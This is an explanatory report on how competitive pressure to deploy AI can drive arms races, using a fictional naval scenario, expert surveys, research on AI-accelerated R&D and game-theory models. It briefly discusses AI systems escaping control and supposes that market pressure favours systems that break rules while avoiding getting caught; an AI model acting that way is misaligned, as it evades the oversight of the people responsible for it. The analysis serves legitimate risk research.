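# Competitive pressure to deploy superhuman AI, and how it feeds arms races

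## The argument and the terms it uses

Competitive pressure to deploy artificial intelligence (AI) is the pressure on companies, armed forces and states to use AI systems because their rivals already do, or soon may. Some researchers in AI safety and international relations argue that this pressure raises the risk of war between great powers and of other large-scale harm. Their argument applies even if every company director and general involved would prefer a slower and more careful world, because each has to respond to what the others do.

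Deployment here means putting an AI system to real use, as distinct from building it. Adoption means the spread of such use through an organisation, a sector or a country. With those two words the argument fits into four premises:

1. AI outperforms people at a growing number of tasks, so its users gain on rivals who rely on people.
2. Losing ground costs so much (bankruptcy for a company, defeat for an armed force, decline for a state) that rivals cannot sit out.
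3. Each of them therefore deploys AI quickly, in every use, and with fewer checks.
4. When all of them do so, war and other large-scale harms become likelier.

The argument needs all four premises to hold, so doubts about them accumulate. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four hold at about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The premises can also hold to different degrees. A lead can be small, a navy can keep half its checks, and the added risk can be anything from negligible to grave.

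### Two navies and a radar contact

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait (the case and its numbers are fictional). Officers on every ship have to classify each radar contact as a fishing boat, an airliner, a drone or a missile. The best officers need 90 seconds per contact and get 92 in 100 right. The northern navy buys an AI system that needs two seconds and gets 97 in 100 right.

The southern navy's officers are as good as they were last year, but that is no longer enough. The north has a relative advantage, meaning a gain measured against a rival's position rather than one's own past. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers about 26 kilometres in the 88 seconds that the northern crews have saved. The south can tolerate falling behind in many areas, but a crew that recognises a missile 26 kilometres too late may lose its ship, and if enough ships are lost, the south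 will lose the strait.

So the south buys a system too. A proper trial, with fog, jamming and crowded shipping lanes, would take two years. That delay is a safety cost, meaning speed, money or performance that an actor gives up to make its AI safer. The admirals cut the trial to four months. They then extend the system from radar to sonar, and from labelling contacts to recommending which ones to fire on. This is delegation, which means letting an AI system decide or act where a person used to. At first an officer must confirm every label. This step is a human check, a point at which a person must approve, or can stop, what a machine is about to do. Each confirmation takes 20 seconds. The south hears a rumour that the north has dropped this step, and drops it as well.

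One night a southern system labels a northern drone as a missile. The southern ship's guidance radar comes on, the northern system classifies that signal as preparation to fire, and within a minute both ships are shooting. Escalation is a conflict's move to more violent or wider means, and here nobody intends it. The machines mislabel 30 of every 1,000 contacts, while the officers mislabelled 80. But colleagues had a minute or more to catch the officers' mistakes before anyone acted on them, and nobody has time to catch the machines' mistakes, so a system that is better at its task can still raise the risk of war.

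The story can also stop early. The north may lose its lead within months, once the south has bought the same software. Taking twenty seconds for confirmation may not matter if radar detects missiles several minutes before they arrive. The admirals may fear firing by accident more than responding slowly, or the two navies may agree on rules for meeting at sea.

### How much support the argument has

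*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing each other's reasons between rounds. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which rivals rapidly develop, deploy and apply AI for strategic or economic advantage, and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5, level with the highest of all the risks, and put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6).

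These figures are averages of the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies, as Saeri and colleagues point out. The threshold for catastrophe was also far below a great-power war. Losses of more than $100 billion would meet it, and a financial accident could cause those. When the experts rated a world with pragmatic safeguards, competitive dynamics was no longer among the risks above 10%, though like all 24 risks it stayed above 5%. The panel evidently thought people can do something about the pressure.

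That matters most for the step from rivalry to fewer checks. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how this step works among companies. One firm trims its safety testing to launch sooner, which improves its expected market position and worsens its competitors', so they trim their testing too. They all end up roughly where they stood relative to one another, with less safety than any of them wanted. Drug makers also compete hard on time to market, but they rarely cut safety in this way, because regulators reject untested drugs, liability for harm is enormous, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. Grey and Segerie find few such safeguards around AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly cautions that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome, so anyone who claims that competition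 is eroding safety has to show it for the setting in question. The third premise may therefore hold in some industries and not in others.

### Superhuman skill and superintelligence

In this report, superhuman AI means an AI system that does a given task better than the best people. A system can be superhuman at one task and poor at another, so the task always has to be specified. The navies' radar software, for example, is superhuman at sorting contacts but could not plan a voyage. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The four premises require only systems that are superhuman at tasks that matter to the competition, not superintelligence.

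US government usage now blurs the distinction. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", so official documents may now use the term for ordinary software such as a spreadsheet assistant. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Some agencies have continued to write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

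As of December 2026, AI's abilities are impressive but very uneven. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checkers by the next day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best models about level with people who have an exceptional record of predicting events. Results are more mixed for research work inside an AI company. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of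 checks on training runs, but they fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A company that deployed such agents everywhere would benefit greatly in some departments but introduce errors in others.

### Building AI and deploying it

People who speak of an "AI race" usually conflate two contests. One is a race to build, in which developers compete to make the most capable system, and the other is a race to deploy, in which organisations compete to use capable systems, whoever made them. A state can lead in one race while trailing in the other.

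AI developers in the United States and China have different priorities. American companies concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and the four largest (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Most Chinese developers, short of advanced chips and steered by state policy, focus on efficient models, wide adoption and machines such as robots and self-driving cars. There are exceptions, such as DeepSeek, whose founder talks about AGI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that what really determines power is the ability to deploy AI at scale, in ports, power grids and hospitals, and that China may already be years ahead in this.

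The four premises primarily concern deployment, because a radar classifier can do no damage until it is in use, for example on a ship. Developers and users also take different shortcuts when they are in a hurry. Developers skip tests of the model, while users skip trials in their own conditions, train staff badly and remove human checks. Users can do this even with a model whose developer was careful.

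### From the 2023 argument to the 2026 one

The best-known form of the argument is in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which lists "AI race" as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, accidents in organisations and AI systems that escape control. The paper dates from the months after Microsoft launched an AI-powered search engine with the words "A race starts today", and it states that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk it discusses. It contains all four premises of the argument, in three settings.

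In the military race, AI speeds up battle, which makes AI more necessary. As an early example of superhuman skill, the paper cites a simulated dogfight in 2020 in which an AI agent beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. A short fictional story follows officers who would prefer a world with less automation but do not trust their adversaries to hold back. They give automated systems more and more of the power to retaliate, until one malfunction starts a war.

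The argument is that even a sane commander might automate weapons. Suppose that automating them brings a 10% chance of losing control and causing extinction, while refraining brings a 99% chance of losing a war. Write E for how bad the commander thinks extinction is, and D for how bad defeat is. Refraining then has an expected harm of 0.99D. If automation removed all danger of defeat, its expected harm would be 0.1E, and the commander would automate whenever E is less than 9.9 times D. People who see defeat as the end of everything they value put E close to D. The rival can reason the same way. If both sides automate and each runs a separate 10% risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and neither has kept an edge over the other. The 10% and 99% are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. If the chance of defeat were 20% instead of 99%, the commander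 would automate only if extinction seemed less than twice as bad as losing.

In the corporate race, a firm without AI is like a clothing maker using hand looms against rivals with industrial ones, and a firm that follows rigorous safety procedures reaches the market later than one that does not. Hendrycks and colleagues support this argument with disasters from other industries. Ford, under pressure from imports, planned to bring out the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing rushed an updated aircraft to market to compete with Airbus, and two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people. These cases establish that rivalry can reduce safety, but not how often it does, because a list of disasters leaves out the competitive industries that stayed safe.

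The third setting is evolutionary pressure, which concerns which AI systems spread rather than who deploys them. Natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions because many developers make different ones, successful systems become the basis for the next generation, and some spread much faster than others. A system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the less scrupulous system may win customers in a market that rewards results. According to the paper, the good intentions of people inside AI companies "do not stand a chance" against such pressure. That claim is too strong if regulators and buyers also help decide which systems spread, as they do with medicines.

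The newest full statement of the argument, from October 2026, starts from superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They think superintelligence might follow quickly, because AI can help build better AI. Whoever built it first might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to overpower all others. That prospect alone could set off an arms race, in which each side builds up military power in response to the other. It could also sharpen the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. The three scholars see three dangers for the United States if it decides to race China.

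One is being overtaken. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the side that started the race.

Racing could also trigger a war. It speeds up military automation and shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, perhaps including decisions about nuclear launch. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both governments may believe they would win. And a government that sees its rival about to pull ahead may consider a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would attack preventively: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

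According to this argument, the gravest danger is losing control of AI altogether. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race leaves less time for research on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. If several groups could each build superintelligence, the least cautious group would set the level of risk for everyone.

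Some writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same fear. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give the United States time to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that the United States would use its lead to work on safety. They find that the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

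Their case is about building superintelligence, which does not yet exist. A reader who thinks it is far off can set aside most of what they write about losing control and still worry about the two navies, whose radar software needs no general intelligence. The stakes also differ, because a decisive advantage would go to one winner and so gives rivals an extreme reason to compete, whereas a company that adopts AI a year late may lose only some of its customers.

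They also doubt that the race they warn against has begun. In their view, China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, though American talk of a race could push it to try. They would prefer the United States to share its safety research, much as it shared information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

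## Why those who do not adopt AI fall behind

In the fictional strait, the southern navy fell behind even though its officers were as good as ever. How often this happens elsewhere depends on how much rivals' actions affect an organisation's success.

A hospital that buys software for spotting tumours on scans catches more cancers early, and its patients benefit just as much if the hospital across town has bought the same software. A trading desk, however, gains from faster software only if it beats its rivals. When a share is briefly too cheap, the fastest trader takes the profit, and the price moves before the second fastest can act. If every desk halves its reaction time, they have all paid for new software and still finish in the same order. A fighter pilot's skill also matters only relative to the opponent's, because the second-best pilot in a dogfight may be killed.

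Some invented numbers illustrate how this affects the decision to adopt AI. Suppose AI costs any organisation 4 units. A trading desk that adopts it gains 1 unit whatever its rival does, and takes another 10 from the rival if the rival lacks AI. A hospital that adopts it gains 10 units whatever its rival does, and takes another 1 from the rival if the rival lacks AI.

| Result for | Neither adopts | It alone adopts | Only its rival adopts | Both adopt |
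|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading desk | 0 | +7 | −10 | −3 |
| Hospital | 0 | +7 | −1 | +6 |

Each trading desk does better by adopting, whatever the other does: it gets +7 rather than 0 if the other holds back, and −3 rather than −10 if the other adopts. So both adopt, and both end up worse off than if neither had. A hospital that holds back mostly misses a benefit that it can collect later. Most organisations fall somewhere between these cases. Even hospitals compete for nurses and insurers' contracts, and even a trading firm gains from using AI to catch fraud among its own staff, whether or not other firms do the same. So better performance at a task is enough to establish the first premise only where a good part of the reward depends on outperforming rivals.

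### How laggards shrink or disappear

The second premise is that falling behind is too damaging to accept. For a company, the danger is running out of money. Suppose a firm makes a product for $100 and sells it for $105. A rival uses AI to cut its own cost to $85 and its price to $95. The firm can match that price and lose $5 on every sale, or keep its price and lose customers. Either way, it can last only as long as its savings do. Most of an industry's productivity growth can come from rivals replacing firms like this one. The economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing during the 1990s came from more productive shops opening and less productive ones closing. A less productive firm can last much longer where customers rarely switch supplier or a regulator limits who may enter the market.

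Armed forces are tested only in war. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed some 10,000 Mahdist soldiers in a morning and lost about 50 dead. Better technology does not decide every war, and the Taliban outlasted an American-led force with far better equipment. If no war comes, an army can lag for decades without anyone noticing. Military leaders therefore lack the regular feedback that a business gets from its sales. They have to guess how much a rival's new system would matter, and cautious leaders err on the high side.

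States decline by growing more slowly than others. They seldom disappear, and conquest has hardly ever removed one since 1945. If two equal economies grow at 3% and 2% a year, the slower one is 64% larger after 25 years, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to 44%. Its citizens may be content with that, but its defence ministry will be less so if the other state is hostile, because that state can now outspend it.

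### Money and reorganisation in military innovation

An armed force may want to keep up with its rivals but be unable to. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz uses his adoption-capacity theory to explain why some forces adopt a major innovation while others, who know just as much about it, do not. According to the theory, adoption depends on how much money and organisational change the innovation requires. The price of the equipment is lower if civilian industry already makes most of it. The organisational change can include how a force trains, how its careers work and what it sees as its job. Horowitz expects this change to come more easily to forces that spend on experiments, define their task broadly, and are young enough that few internal groups can block it.

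Aircraft carriers required both a great deal of money and extensive reorganisation. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918, but for years its admirals saw carriers mainly as support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies went further in making them the main striking force, and the Soviet Union never built a carrier fleet to match the American one. Nuclear weapons were also expensive but required less reorganisation, so a state that could afford them could add them to its existing forces. Suicide bombing needed only cheap materials but was hard to fit into an established group. Hamas and al-Qaeda adopted it, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both older and experienced with bombs, did not.

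Horowitz also writes that states that cannot adopt a new weapon can ally with a state that has it, find a cheaper way to counter it (such as submarines against carriers), or stay out of conflicts. Japan and West Germany, for example, relied on American nuclear weapons instead of building their own. The claim that rivals cannot sit out therefore fits states that have no powerful ally and no cheap counter, but not all states.

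For AI, the theory suggests that organisational change will be harder than paying for the technology. Any navy can rent a capable model, but far fewer can retrain crews, reorganise their data and rewrite their procedures around it. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz argued that an early lead would be short if commercial firms drove the technology, because their products spread easily, and would last longer for AI built for purely military uses. One weakness of the theory is that it is much easier to tell which navy was ready for carriers after the war than before it.

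### Spreading a technology or inventing it first

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, asks a similar question about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a state's rise depends decisively on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, that many industries can use and that keeps improving. To spread one, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to local jobs, more than it needs a few brilliant laboratories. Many scholars had instead assumed that a state rises by dominating the newest industries and keeping the profits of invention.

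Ding studies three industrial revolutions. In explaining Britain's rise, he puts more weight on the spread of iron machinery through many trades than on cotton mills, the usual explanation. Britain's large supply of skilled mechanics made that spread possible. In the late nineteenth century, the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories and training many mechanical engineers, even though Germany led the world in the chemical industry, the most scientific business of its day. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. Ding argues that it did not because American industries as a whole adopted computers faster, helped by universities that trained more software engineers.

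Three cases cannot rule out other causes, such as the United States being larger than Britain or Japan's financial crash. But they do help show how much hurry the argument can justify. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not get most of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920. If AI follows that pattern, a few months' lead in inventing it will barely affect the balance of power, and the race that matters will be a slow one to train people and reorganise work. Ding has judged China weaker at spreading new technology than at producing it, while the Stimson Center thinks China may lead in deployment, but both think the advantage comes from using the technology.

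Unlike an electric motor, however, AI can already do part of the work of improving AI, which could make being first matter more than it did in any of Ding's cases.

### AI that helps to build AI

The most direct evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Its staff studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

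The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

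Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That reason is slight evidence for the first premise, since companies do not usually hide information that their rivals could not use.

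Measurements from inside the companies also support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how its researchers use AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to the 46% mentioned earlier, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35% by October. The models may not have improved by that much, because the researchers may also have become better at choosing what to hand over. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. People who value a tool that highly will not willingly work without it while a competitor has it. The tool is also expensive. The median researcher uses $2,400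 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the top of the range at $23,000.

Anthropic tracks the share of its research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index weights each task by the time it would take a human, and Claude produced some of the ratings behind it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents such figures as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. Of the three measures from companies and evaluators, only METR's concerns speed, which decides whether a lead grows. An agent can succeed at twice as many tasks without the next model arriving any sooner, if other work is what delays that model.

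In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra offers a rough calculation to explain why so much help has only doubled the pace. She works at METR but took no part in the study and writes in a personal capacity. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. If each used to supply half, and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is √(L × C), so tripling it with C unchanged takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes four to nine times as much labour. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the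 easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The calculation can support opposite conclusions about leads. A tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace of research, so a rival with weaker AI but more chips for experiments could make up some of the difference. But faster research may also produce better AI, which would speed up research further. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation then reaches superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

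METR reports, however, that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. OpenAI's researchers complain that the agents have poor research judgement. In October OpenAI withdrew three AI-generated mathematical manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others the same day. The Rundown AI expects AI research to bring a similar burden of checking, and faster drafting does not reduce the time checking takes.

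Forecasters have tended to underestimate how much AI R&D is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Part of the reason is that companies' unreleased models are stronger than their public ones, and the acceleration is hard to see without them. A rival government that looks only at products on sale would underestimate the leader's advantage, but it might overestimate that advantage once it learns that hidden models exist.

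### Two rivals six months apart

A simple model illustrates why it matters whether a lead grows or fades. It measures capability in months of progress at the old pace, so the leader and the follower each used to gain 1 a month. The leader starts at 6 and the follower at 0, and the gap stays at 6 as long as neither changes speed.

Suppose two competitors each make 1 unit of research progress a month, and the leader is at 6 units when the follower is at 0. AI then doubles the leader's pace to 2 units a month, while the follower, without AI, stays at 1. A year later the leader is at 30 and the follower at 12. The gap has tripled to 18 units, and the follower needs another year and a half to reach the leader's current level.

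But the follower's AI improves as well. Suppose anyone's research doubles in speed at level 6, where the leader began. The follower reaches that level in month six, when the leader is at level 18. From then on, both gain 2 levels a month and the gap stays at 12. The follower is still six months behind, as it was at the start, but each of those months now contains twice as much progress. A lead of the same length in time can therefore become more valuable, and more frightening to the side without it.

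The result changes again if the follower keeps its old pace but also copies a quarter of the remaining gap each month. At a gap of 6, it copies 1.5 in the first month while the leader's greater speed adds 1, so the gap shrinks to 5.5. The gap keeps shrinking toward 4, where the two amounts are equal. In general, the gap settles at the leader's extra speed divided by the fraction copied each month. If the follower can copy only a twentieth of the gap each month, the gap grows toward 20 instead.

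| Assumption | Gap after 12 months (start: 6) |
|---|---|
| Both keep the old pace | 6 |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 18 |
| The follower doubles six months later | 12 |
| Only the leader doubles; follower copies a quarter of the gap monthly | 4.1 |
| Only the leader doubles; follower copies a twentieth monthly | 12.4 |

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which is compatible with every row but the first. The other rows differ in how soon followers get the same help and how fast they can copy, and nobody has measured either as carefully as the pace.

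### Why leads fade

Falling prices help followers. The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, over three years. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's model o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a level of performance is first reached, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that competition soon removes the premium companies can charge for a new capability.

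Finishing a real job takes more than achieving a benchmark score, though. One reader of the estimate objected that it also involves retries, verification and a person who signs off the result, and that the cost of these probably falls far more slowly. Another asked how much of the estimated fall reflects AI companies selling at a loss.

Falling prices help leaders as well as followers. The economist Alex Tabarrok points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that the leading companies' models are becoming more capable and also cheaper to run at any given level of capability, so he thinks freely available models are less of a threat than they appear. Whether he is right depends on whether the buyer needs to outperform rivals. A hospital can buy last year's best tumour detection at a small fraction of last year's price and get everything it wanted, but a trading desk that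 buys last year's best trading model saves money on a system that loses to this year's.

A follower can also learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to imitate them, all without access to the strong model's inner workings. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, considers this a major reason the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard narrowed from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that reproduced a stronger model's ability to follow instructions for $600, and compares that with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's Llama model. The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the Stanford team started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained. The gap did narrow, but the leaderboard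 figures don't show how much of the change came from distillation and how much from Chinese developers' own research.

Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. If a company keeps its strongest model, the one driving the acceleration, for its own research, competitors cannot distill it. But the company also earns nothing from customers on a model it withholds, and the premium for a new capability does not last. Commercial developers, unlike a secret government project, therefore have a reason to sell access to their strongest models, even though that access lets others catch up.

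Rivals can use espionage to get around secrecy. Soviet spies inside the American atomic bomb project helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. AI is a more compact target because a trained model is a file of numbers. A thief who copied the file would have the whole model, whereas distillation yields only an imitation. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model widely, and would have to steal again when the next model came out unless the theft also revealed how to build one.

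The last obstacle for the leader is its own bureaucracy. Having the best model is necessary for a military edge, as Elbaum says, but the armed forces still have to integrate, test and deploy it. If the leader's armed forces need 24 months to put a new model into service and the follower's need 12, a follower that gets an equivalent model six months after the leader will have it in service in month 18, six months before the leader does. Production can take even longer, and a lead in the software that guides aircraft or missiles is worth little until enough of them have been built. The United States chose the builder of its F-35 fighter in 2001 and declared the first squadron ready for combat in 2015.

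A lead that fades can produce as much haste as one that grows. Elbaum's remedy for distillation is for the Pentagon to post liaison staff inside AI companies, arrange a period of exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release, and use that time to turn them into working military tools quickly. He wants automated safety limits on the process, but a head start that expires in a few months is still a strong reason to deploy within those months.

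### When waiting is fatal, costly or wise

Waiting to adopt AI is fatal when success depends only on ranking ahead of rivals, the decisive contest may come without warning, the loser gets no second chance, and no ally or cheap countermeasure is available. A small trading firm that competes entirely on speed meets these conditions. A state might too if a rival were close to a decisive advantage, though leads that large create other problems, including the temptation to attack first. Few hospitals, tax offices or even armies come close to meeting all of these conditions.

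More commonly, waiting leads to gradual losses. A manufacturer whose competitors adopt AI first loses some customers each year and can win some of them back once it has caught up. How much it loses depends largely on how long catching up takes, and on Horowitz's and Ding's accounts the slow part is preparing people and procedures. An organisation can start this early by training staff, putting its data in order and running trials, without letting AI make any important decisions. It can then deploy quickly if a rival's lead turns out to be real.

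The case for adopting late is strongest when most of the gain from AI doesn't depend on being ahead of rivals and the price is falling. Suppose an insurer could use AI to read claims, which would be worth $500,000 a year but cost $1 million a year at present prices. Adopting now would lose the firm $500,000 in the first year. If the price falls 13-fold by the following year, the annual cost drops to about $77,000, and the insurer gains $423,000 a year from then on. By waiting, it can also learn which systems failed at other firms. A 1993 study of 50 product categories by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis offers some support for waiting. They found that almost half of the pioneering firms failed, and that the firms leading early in a market's growth had typically entered many years after the pioneer. This evidence applies only loosely here, because they studied firms that sell new products, not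 firms that use new technology.

Even a navy may be better off finishing its tests before deploying a system. In the strait, the southern admirals saved 20 months by cutting their trial short. Suppose the chance of war in those 20 months was 2%, and that fighting without the system would have raised the chance of defeat by 50 percentage points. Deploying early then lowered their overall risk of defeat by 1 percentage point. If the untested system brought more than a 1% risk of starting an equally disastrous war by mistake, the full trial was the better choice, even for admirals who cared only about their own side. If the chance of war had been 40%, deploying early would have lowered the risk of defeat by 20 percentage points, and they would have been right to hurry.

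## Models of races in which safety costs speed

When the southern admirals compared a full trial with an early launch, they treated the chance of war as fixed, but the two navies respond to each other. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, in which each actor's best choice depends on what the others choose. It can explain why actors who all see a danger may still race towards it.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Once enough firms compete, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to harm it more than benefit it. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Such firms might all prefer a slower race, but whether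 they can get one depends on what each gains by rushing while the others hold back.

### Three games and how each race ends

Suppose each navy either tests its system fully or rushes it into service. The scores below are invented. Higher scores are better, and the south's score comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | North tests | North rushes |
|---|---|---|
| South tests | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| South rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

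As with the two trading desks, each navy does better by rushing, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other tests, 1 rather than 0 if it rushes). So both rush and get 1, although both could have had 3. A promise to test changes nothing, because each side gains by breaking it. The race ends only if the navies can punish each other later or if something changes the scores, such as an agreement with penalties. A penalty of 3 points for rushing would be enough, because each navy would then do better by testing, whatever the other does (3 rather than 2 if the other tests, 0 rather than −2 if it rushes).

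| Stag hunt | North tests | North rushes |
|---|---|---|
| South tests | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| South rushes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, but can each catch a hare alone. Here only the score for rushing alone has changed, from 5 to 2, perhaps because an untested system could easily start a war. Each navy now prefers to test if the other tests, but still prefers to rush if the other rushes. Assuring each navy that the other will test can therefore end the race without any penalty. With these scores, the south should test if it thinks the north is more than 50% likely to test.

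| Chicken | North tests | North rushes |
|---|---|---|
| South tests | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| South rushes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A double rush is now the worst result for both navies, so the race ends when one gives way. Each has a reason to look unable to stop, for example by announcing a launch date it cannot take back, but if both do this, both rush. A navy that convinces its rival that it will test gives the rival a reason to rush, since the rival then scores 5 instead of 3. With these scores, rushing is the better choice whenever the other side is more than one-third likely to test.

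*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But one situation can fit more than one game, depending on how much the actors value each outcome. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts how in 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

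### When a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

The August 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that, for superintelligence, which of these two games applies depends on the chance of doom, p. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and that both sides get 0 if neither builds. A side that builds alone wins with probability 1 − p and otherwise brings doom on everyone, so its expected score is (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p. If p is below 10%, this score is above 0, so each side would rather build when the other waits, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If p is above 10%, each side would rather wait as long as the other does, and the game is a stag hunt. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%.

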